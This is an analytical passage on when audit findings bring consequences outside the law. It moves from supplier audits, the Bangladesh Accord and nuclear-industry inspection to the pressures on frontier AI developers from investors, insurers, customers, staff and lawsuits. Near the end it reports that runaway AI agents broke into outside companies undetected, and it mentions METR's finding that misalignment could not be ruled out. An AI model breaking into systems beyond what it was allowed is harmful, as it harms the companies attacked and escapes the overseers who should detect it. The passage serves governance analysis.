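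Still, all these descriptions came from regulators that had investigated, heard the company's reply and imposed a sanction or public censure, so investors had little reason to doubt them. Investors would trust a report less if it came from an auditor that the company had chosen and paid, and a company that had not reached a settlement would be freer to dispute the findings.

The British estimates are also fragile. When Armour and colleagues put back the cases they had dropped because of leaks or other complications, the sample doubled to 80 and the average fall in value shrank from 1.68 to 0.92 percent, which was no longer statistically different from zero on one of their two tests. The contrast between customers and outsiders remained. They also checked whether the fall in value just reflected the loss of profit from the forbidden practice, by comparing misconduct that clearly made money,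 such as mis-selling, with misconduct that didn't, such as losing customers' data. They found no difference, but with only 26 cases they could have missed one.

A bigger gap is that none of these studies measured whether companies changed their conduct. A 2 percent fall in a company's share price gives it and its competitors a reason to behave better, but doesn't show that they did.

### Gap's audits before and after a threat

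Research on clothing suppliers does measure conduct, and it comes closer than any workplace safety research to comparing the same finding with and without a penalty.

Gap, the American clothing retailer, buys from factories in countries such as China, India and Vietnam. Its auditors visit each factory about once a year, for a day or two, to check the fire exits, compare payroll records with the law and interview workers. Each violation lowers a factory's score, and a factory that scores below a fixed threshold fails. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) covers audits at 1,366 factories in 33 countries from 2010 to 2019.

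Until mid-2016, when a factory failed an audit, Gap's staff helped it plan repairs, explained how to reduce overtime and followed up on progress. They almost never ended the relationship. New managers then kept the help but had purchasing staff, who decided where orders went, tell failing factories that they had to pass the next audit or risk losing Gap's business. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *Good intentions don't fix compliance violations*, Gap dropped more than 40 percent of the factories that failed twice in a row in 2017 and 2018.

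Amengual and Distelhorst compared factories that had narrowly failed with factories that had narrowly passed, much as the study of OSHA's press releases compared penalties just above and just below a threshold. The more than 700 possible violations have different point values, and even the auditors did not know a factory's score until they entered the results into a computer back at the office. Whether a borderline factory passed or failed was therefore close to random.

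| | Help only, 2010–14 | Help and a threat, 2016–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of just failing on the next audit score | −1.2 points; could be chance | +11.6 points |
| Range of uncertainty | −4.0 to +1.6 | +2.8 to +20.4 |
| Effect of just failing as measured by independent auditors | −4 points; could be chance | +29 points |

The threat made a borderline factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass its next audit. The independent auditors came from Better Work, a programme run by the International Labour Organization and a part of the World Bank. They visited unannounced and generally didn't know how Gap's grades worked, so they had no reason to inflate results for factories that Gap was trying to improve. The estimate of 29 from their visits is based on only a few dozen audits, so its direction matters more than its exact size.

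This is hard to reconcile with the view that audits work mainly by teaching. Failing factories got more teaching than passing ones in both periods, but the extra teaching made no detectable difference until they could lose orders. The early audits may still have helped, because factories that passed also received a list of their violations and a plan for fixing them. The study measures only what a failing grade adds to that, not the effect of the list itself.

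The comparison between the two periods also assumes that nothing else made suppliers respond more to failing grades after 2016. Gap had been concentrating its orders on fewer suppliers, which would make each of them keener to keep its business. Amengual and Distelhorst found that help alone had not worked on Gap's long-standing or high-volume suppliers, which makes this explanation less likely. Factories that failed under the new policy still had an average of 16.3 violations at their next audit, down from 21.6. The most serious violations, such as blocked emergency exits, fell from 0.8 per factory to 0.2.

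### When a buyer's threat works

Gap often buys more than a third of a factory's output, so losing Gap's business would hurt the factory. Narrowly failing an audit raised the next score by about 26 points among factories that had supplied Gap for at least six years, but had close to no effect among newer suppliers. The published version, *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (2025), adds that suppliers responded most when they faced strong competition within their product category, which makes them easier for Gap to replace.

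Buyers do not always want to use this power. *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* compared another clothing and equipment retailer's audit results with its purchase orders. The retailer had a strong reputation for attention to working conditions, and it did drop factories with very poor records. But factories that improved did not get more orders. If anything, orders tended to grow where standards had worsened. The retailer's purchasing therefore gave factories a reason to avoid very poor audit results, but no reason to improve beyond that.

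Not every supplier can respond to pressure from buyers, either. In Boudreau's (2021) experiment in Bangladesh, buyers enforced a requirement for worker safety committees. Only the well-managed factories improved, and workers at the poorly managed ones became less satisfied with their jobs. Gap's combination of help and threats may therefore have been better than threats alone, though nobody has tested threats alone.

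### Binding terms in Bangladesh

Gap's managers adopted the threat partly because of the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which killed more than a thousand people, many of them making clothes for export. Western brands had run their own safety programmes in the country for years. These were voluntary, as Worker Rights Consortium's *Accord Update* (2018) points out, so a brand that found a dangerous factory could keep buying from it without breaking any enforceable promise.

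After the collapse, brands and unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety In Bangladesh*, a contract under which each brand had to require its suppliers to accept inspections and make the resulting repairs. A factory that refused got a notice and then a warning, and could recover its standing by making progress. If it still refused, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it. According to the International Accord, which continued the programme, refusing to evacuate an unsafe building also counted as refusal, and a factory caught in fraud lost its place at once.

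This closed two loopholes in the older audits. A factory that lost one brand could previously sell to another, but now it lost all the signatories at once. A brand could also no longer decide for itself to put low prices ahead of safe factories, because the unions could take it to arbitration. They did so twice, and the two brands settled and paid more than $2.3 million towards repairs, according to The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord*.

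*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) reports that by 2018 inspectors had recorded 131,953 serious fire, structural and electrical hazards in 1,621 factories and confirmed that 97,235 of those hazards, or 74 percent, had been repaired. The Accord had cut off 96 factories, about one for every 17 that remained. The trade publication Just Style later put the number of factories cut off at 133. By then, 1,068 of the 1,610 inspected factories had completed more than 90 percent of their original repairs.

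The timing is some evidence that enforcement mattered. Factories had corrected only 33 percent of hazards in 2015, before the cases against the two brands (Worker Rights Consortium, 2018). Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017) put progress at 77 percent two years later, counting some repairs that factories had reported but inspectors had not yet verified. Large repairs take years anyway, so the arbitrations can't explain the whole increase.

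Factories did the cheap repairs first, even with their orders at stake. *Accord Update* (2017), by the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights group that supported the programme, noted that the unfinished fifth included a disproportionate share of the expensive work, such as sprinkler systems and major structural changes.

There is no proper comparison group. Rana Plaza frightened owners, brands and the government at the same time, and some of these factories would have made repairs without the Accord. Much of the evidence also comes from the programme and its supporters. But voluntary programmes had left so many hazards in place for years that it would be surprising if they had suddenly fixed 97,000 of them. The terms that bind the brands are probably a large part of the explanation. The Clean Clothes Campaign evidently agrees. When a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over inspections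 in Bangladesh, the campaign's *Memo on the RMG Sustainability Council* described the power to cut factories off from buyers as critical to the Accord's success and called for the council's independence to be restored.

### Nuclear plants and their insurers

Unlike a clothing factory, a nuclear power station is hard to replace, so the American nuclear industry relies on people other than buyers to punish a bad report.

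After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other plants, and rates what they find. The reports are confidential. *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) reports that the utilities' chief executives meet several times a year and may not miss the meeting where they discuss the plant evaluations. Michael Morris, who ran a utility with dozens of power plants, said he always knew exactly how his nuclear reactors were doing but was less sure about his coal units.

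Chemical executives also met under Responsible Care, with no visible effect on pollution, so embarrassment in a boardroom can't be the whole method. INPO has three things that the chemical programme lacked:

- Its own inspectors produce the ratings, so an executive can't hide behind self-reported progress.
- A bad rating costs money. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, list an effect on insurance among the consequences, along with follow-up that can go as far as the company's board, changes of leadership and pressure that can lead to a shutdown.
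- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant, and has acted on INPO's assessments before.

The utilities also have an unusual reason to care about each other's safety. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on liability for nuclear accidents, makes the plants one another's insurers. As an invented example, if an accident cost $10 billion and 100 plants split the bill equally, each would pay $100 million. An accident anywhere would also turn the public against all of them. A document published by the NRC likewise says the industry accepted INPO because it recognized that one utility's actions affect all the others.

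INPO's ratings also show insurers how carefully each plant is run, which reduces the risk that being insured makes its operator careless. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure, which would make voluntary membership compulsory in practice. That is one commentator's opinion, but it fits the fact that every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member.

### Has it made plants safer?

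Ho Nieh, who chairs the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told E&E News that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) makes the present level of safety possible and that its inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The article, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, adds that the country has had no nuclear accident since INPO's creation. But Nieh is hardly a detached observer, since the NRC works closely with INPO and the two jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

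The absence of accidents is weaker evidence of good inspections than it seems. Suppose 100 reactors run for 45 years. If each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a serious accident in any year, the chance that none occurs is 91 percent. If mediocre inspections made the risk ten times higher, the chance would still be 41 percent.

More ordinary measures of performance, such as unplanned shutdowns, would be more useful, but every utility belongs to INPO, so there are no similar American plants outside it for comparison. The utilities also learned from Three Mile Island and from decades of experience. Jeff Place of INPO gave utility staff most of the credit for the industry's improvement in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO has probably helped, but nobody knows by how much.

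Its hold on the industry is also less secure than it was. Several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. If Devanney is right about insurance, they will have trouble staying out for long.

### Four conditions

These cases suggest that a finding is likely to have consequences outside the law when someone other than the regulator meets four conditions:

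1. They learn of the finding.
2. They bear the harm themselves, or a contract binds them to act.
3. They can hurt the firm.
4. They have alternatives to the firm.

| Who could punish | Learned of the finding | Bore the harm or had to act | Could hurt the firm | Had alternatives | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and investors, UK mis-selling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large loss of market value |
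| Customers and investors, UK money laundering | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No detectable loss |
| Gap before mid-2016 | Yes | No | Often | Yes | Failing made no difference |
| Brands in the Bangladesh Accord | Yes | Bound by contract | Yes, jointly | Yes | Most hazards repaired |
| Nuclear insurers and other utilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few | Probably safer plants |

The list is inferred from a handful of cases, and only the Gap study has strong evidence about cause and effect. Gap after 2016 also fits the list imperfectly, because the company did not suffer when a factory cheated its workers and no contract forced it to act. It acted because activists had made its suppliers' conduct a threat to its reputation and new managers took that threat seriously. That motive can disappear when the managers change, which is a good reason to prefer a contract.

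An audit's findings can be shared with those able to punish a company without being published. Reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reach insurers and the chief executives of other nuclear utilities but not the newspapers, and plant staff may be more candid as a result. But people who don't see the reports, including those who live near the plant, can't act on the findings.

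When the danger is to the public, the second condition is the one that fails most often. Everyone could read about a bank's lax controls on money laundering, and its customers could have moved their accounts within a week, but they had no reason to. Customers will punish harm to strangers only if someone makes it the customers' problem too, through liability, a shared insurance bill or a contract like the Accord.

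A brand that can hurt a factory by leaving can usually also buy elsewhere, but some brands can do only one of these. A small brand may have dozens of factories to choose from but buy too little for any factory owner to worry about losing its orders. Joining with other brands solves that. A brand that relies on one factory for half its stock could ruin the factory by leaving, but the factory's owner knows that the brand would lose that stock.

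## Which consequences outside the AI statutes can reach a frontier developer?

A company that builds its products on one AI model is in much the same position as a brand that gets half its stock from one factory. It can hurt its supplier by leaving, but it would also hurt itself. Customers are one of the groups that could punish a frontier developer without using the new AI laws. The table applies the four conditions to each group.

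| Who could punish | Learn of the finding? | Bear the harm or have to act? | Can hurt the developer? | Have alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | If someone publishes it | Only if the share price falls | Yes, by selling | Yes |
| Insurers | Yes, if they ask before selling cover | Up to the policy limit | A little | Yes, they can refuse |
| Government and corporate buyers | If someone publishes it or the contract requires it | Mostly faults in the product | Yes, if they are large | A few |
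| Staff | Often | No more than anyone else | Yes, if they act together | Yes |
| People harmed, through the courts | Often only after they sue | Yes | Yes, but only afterwards | Not needed |

### Investors

Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83 each in November, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). According to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), the price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Four weeks earlier, METR had called Anthropic's evidence inadequate for ruling out misalignment. The review didn't stop investors from buying at that price, though they might have paid even more without it. They had no strong reason to react, because METR had also agreed that the risk was probably low.

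If investors reacted to a finding by lowering Anthropic's value by 1 percent, shareholders would lose $15 billion, or 15,000 times the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation. But British investors barely reacted when a company's misconduct harmed outsiders, and outsiders would suffer most of the harm from an AI catastrophe. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company said little about the risks to everyone else.

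Anthropic's shareholders can sell their shares if they are unhappy with the company, but they can't outvote its founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing required before it could sell shares to the public, a company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the directors. This arrangement also protects managers from shareholders who want them to release models faster.

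Anthropic still needs investors' goodwill. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Even with the $79 billion from the share sale, Anthropic would need about $590 billion more from customers or new funding over the coming years.

### When an audit contradicts a safety claim

Shareholders can also sue if a company misled them, so an audit finding can have legal consequences without any AI statute. Suppose a developer tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous biological abilities before release. In March, an auditor reports that the developer skipped the test for one model. The developer repeats the claim in June, the lapse becomes public in September, and the shares fall. The audit report is evidence that the June statement was false and that executives had reason to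 know it.

A court has already used safety records in a similar way. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a lawsuit that investors brought against General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise. After one of its cars hit a pedestrian in 2023, Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. The car had in fact dragged her about 20 feet, and reporting rules required Cruise to tell regulators what had happened. The court compared the two accounts and found that they differed enough for the case to proceed.

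Whether investors can sue over a company's claim depends heavily on its wording. The court let investors sue over Cruise's statement that its cars had "Level 4" autonomy, because an industry standard defines the term, but not over "fully driverless". In a case against Tesla, a court dismissed claims about words such as "superhuman" as vague corporate optimism, according to the Daily Journal. Pao and colleagues therefore advise companies to use plain, non-technical language in public, which is sensible legal advice but means investors learn less. Companies also benefit from being vague under the Illinois audit law.

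Anthropic's own warnings may protect it too. It told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so shareholders would struggle to show that it had hidden that danger. But a warning that safeguards might fail could be misleading if an auditor had already reported a failure. The State of AI, a newsletter, notes that Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little consequence until it had to do so in a document that creates legal liability.

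Few securities cases have tested this for AI safety. Fortune (2026) reports that investors filed 51 AI-related class actions in the US in five years, and that most alleged that companies had exaggerated what their AI could do. These suits also compensate shareholders rather than the people an AI system has harmed.

Consumer protection law applies whatever happens to the share price. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC has demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about security incidents, safeguards and marketing. The agency can use them to compare what the companies knew with what they told the public, much as California is doing in its suit against OpenAI. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. It also expects disproportionate scrutiny from the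 Trump administration. If it is right, the pressure may depend more on politics than on what an auditor finds.

### Insurers

An insurer can ask for an audit report before it sells cover, can refuse a careless customer, and pays if something goes wrong. This seems to have helped in nuclear power, but insurers may be too small for frontier AI. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also questioned whether insurers have the expertise.

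An insurer cares about harm only up to its policy limit. Suppose it sells $500 million of cover for $10 million a year and doubles the premium after a bad audit. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would earn the extra $10 million in about 80 minutes. Refusing cover would matter more, but only if the company's customers or lenders required it.

Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) urged governments to settle these requests. Exclusions would leave developers to pay for their own accidents, which would give them more reason to be careful but remove an outsider who might have asked for an audit. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to buy only from frontier developers with explicit AI cover.

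Some insurers now specialise in AI, and two of the paper's authors work for one, the AI Underwriting Company. But no frontier developer appears to have disclosed a premium or policy that depends on an audit. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that insurers first need trusted outside assessments to price the risk. Freedman has a stake in that conclusion because he runs Fathom, an organisation that supports licensed private verifiers. If he and Hadfield are right, insurers can't press developers to act on audits until good audits exist.

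### Government and corporate buyers

In 2026, the US government used its position as a customer to try to punish Anthropic for being too restrictive. Nolan reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the label in September.

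Anthropic was still fighting the decision when it filed to sell shares in October. Losing a very large customer had not made it give up a restriction it cared about, though federal sales may have been a small part of its revenue. The dispute also shows that a powerful buyer may want fewer safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues propose that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. A contract could let an agency stop paying if a serious audit finding went unresolved for 60 days. Officials would then not have to decide during a crisis whether a finding was bad enough to justify ending the contract.

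Corporate customers switch suppliers when a product disappoints them. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that compared poorly with its rivals'. Customers have less reason to leave because a product endangers other people, and some safeguards annoy them.

In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was promising 85 percent fewer interruptions for medical and biology questions, and about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session for some users. This shows that Anthropic thought customers wanted fewer interruptions. It doesn't show that the safeguards got weaker, because the change may only have removed false alarms. OpenAI instead warned customers that its safeguards might stop legitimate work.

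Large customers can still negotiate terms when their own money is at risk. According to Sellers (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), Anthropic has agreed to some indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, with no upper limit. When the other party is a customer, an indemnity gives Anthropic more to lose from a fault, but it also gives the customer less reason to ask what auditors found.

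### Staff

Employees may learn of a finding before anyone else, and skilled researchers can easily leave for another job. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, resigned in September 2026, saying that its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving (The State of AI). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, according to Digital Market Reports. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio then called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

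It is hard to show that any of this changed a decision. Anthropic promised to let in embedded evaluators in the same month that Coxon resigned, but no public evidence connects the two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the aim was to make commitments about the pace of AI development verifiable.

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed the board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman. Nearly all employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. But they were defending their chief executive, and perhaps the value of their shares. Shares also give staff a reason to tolerate a bad audit finding, because publicising it or delaying a model could cost them money.

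If the employees most worried about safety resign one at a time, the company also loses the people most likely to insist that it act on the next finding. They would have more influence if they announced as a group, in advance, which finding would make them leave, but organising such a group inside a company is difficult.

### Lawsuits after an accident

Ordinary lawsuits can cost a developer a great deal. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, 1,500 times the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation, and Sellers reports that its insurance did not cover the full amount. A lawsuit over safety could be harder to win, because the victims might have to show which model caused the harm and what the company should have done differently.

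An audit finding that a developer left unaddressed would help a plaintiff prove negligence. American courts often treat a company as negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The finding shows that the company knew of the danger, the auditor's recommendation shows what it could have done, and the date of the finding shows how long it had to act.

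Unfortunately, this also gives the company a reason to prefer an audit that finds nothing. Suppose a fault has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, and a repair costing $5 million a year would remove the risk. Victims would have a 20 percent chance of winning if no auditor had reported the fault, and an 80 percent chance if the company had ignored a report. (These numbers are invented.)

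| What the company does | Average cost to the company per year |
|---|---|
| Hires a weak auditor, who misses the fault | $2 million |
| Hires a thorough auditor and ignores the finding | $8 million |
| Hires a thorough auditor and makes the repair | $5 million |

Once a thorough auditor has reported the fault, the company saves money by repairing it. But it saves even more by hiring a weak auditor instead, even though the repair would prevent $10 million of expected damage a year. Courts could change this by treating a weak audit as a sign of carelessness. If that raised the victims' chance of winning above 50 percent, the thorough audit and the repair would become the cheapest choice.

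A company can also have its lawyers commission the review, so that it may count as confidential legal advice and victims might be unable to obtain the report. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege. Illinois developers will have to publish a redacted version of the required audit, but they could run a privileged trial audit first. That would help them repair faults early, but would also let them leave unrepaired the faults that are expensive to fix and look for an official auditor less likely to notice them.

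The first victims of runaway AI agents were companies with the means to sue, but a company can't sue over an attack it never learns about. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield point out that nobody detected the break-ins at the time, and that the public knows about them only because Anthropic disclosed them.

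### Promises made before the audit

A developer could promise before an audit to accept particular consequences if the result is bad. Few such promises exist, and developers can withdraw most of them.

| Promise | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No release until an auditor approves | No leading developer appears to have made it |
| The auditor may publish its findings | In place for METR at Anthropic and for OpenAI's four assessors, with redactions |
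| The auditor may take an unanswered finding to a regulator | Not in place; Brundage and colleagues propose that regulators see full reports in some cases |
| Directors receive the full report | Proposed by Brundage and colleagues |
| Directors must answer each finding | Not in place at the leading developers |

**Approval before release** by an auditor would have the largest effect, as government approval would. Anthropic says it may delay or cancel a release if its tests show a need for more work, but it makes that decision itself. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't be a real check because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Anthropic could also revoke a veto, unless it granted the veto in a contract that someone else could enforce. A veto would also encourage the developer to choose a lenient auditor.

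**A right to publish** is already in use, but its value depends on what the company can redact. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know the evidence exists but can't check it. If METR could send the full version to a regulator, the regulator could check the evidence without competitors seeing it.

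**Duties on directors** would make it harder for a finding to go no further than the safety team. Connecticut has passed a law requiring large frontier developers to send their directors a quarterly summary of internal reports of catastrophic risk, according to Pao and colleagues. Directors who had read such a warning could not easily tell a court that they knew nothing about it. But a duty to inform directors does not itself require them to respond. A duty to respond could be modelled on the EU's requirement that large online platforms respond to their auditors.

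*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar commitment by OpenAI to publish summaries of security audit findings and of how it responded to them. The quoted text sets no deadline and does not require OpenAI to fix anything.

Anthropic's promise to pause shows how such commitments can weaken. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that employees told one critic that the policy "binds them to a mast". But from the start, the policy included a clause that let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. According to the article, each later weakening came at a higher company valuation. This is consistent with a pause becoming more expensive, but Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that almost any change would have fitted the same pattern.

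### Could a few large customers be enough?

The main difficulty is that a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who have no dealings with the developer. A company worth $1.5 trillion has far more to lose than the electric utility in Shavell's example, so liability could deter it from causing quite large accidents. But the same limit applies once the harm exceeds what it can pay.

Still, a few large customers could be enough to make a developer fix a problem if losing them would cost more than the fix. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $185 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by 10 percent, delaying it for 30 days would cost about $554 million in sales. If customers who provided 3.3 percent of revenue left for one quarter, the loss could outweigh the cost of that delay.

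The race between developers changes this calculation. Suppose a month's delay lets a rival take 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue for a year. The delay would then cost Anthropic $6.8 billion, as much as it would lose if customers providing 40 percent of its revenue left for a quarter. It is hard to imagine so many customers leaving over a danger to other people, especially if the rival's model has the same fault.

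The customers would do better to put the same clause in their contracts with every leading developer. If each contract let them withhold payment while a serious finding was unresolved, no developer could win their business by ignoring its auditor. Large insurers or investors could set a similar condition for cover or new funding. Applying the same terms to every developer might also suit Anthropic, which, as Mowshowitz reads it, will slow down only if the whole industry does. However, someone would have to organise the customers, and competition law might limit what they could agree. A developer that sold mainly to other customers could still go ahead despite a serious finding.
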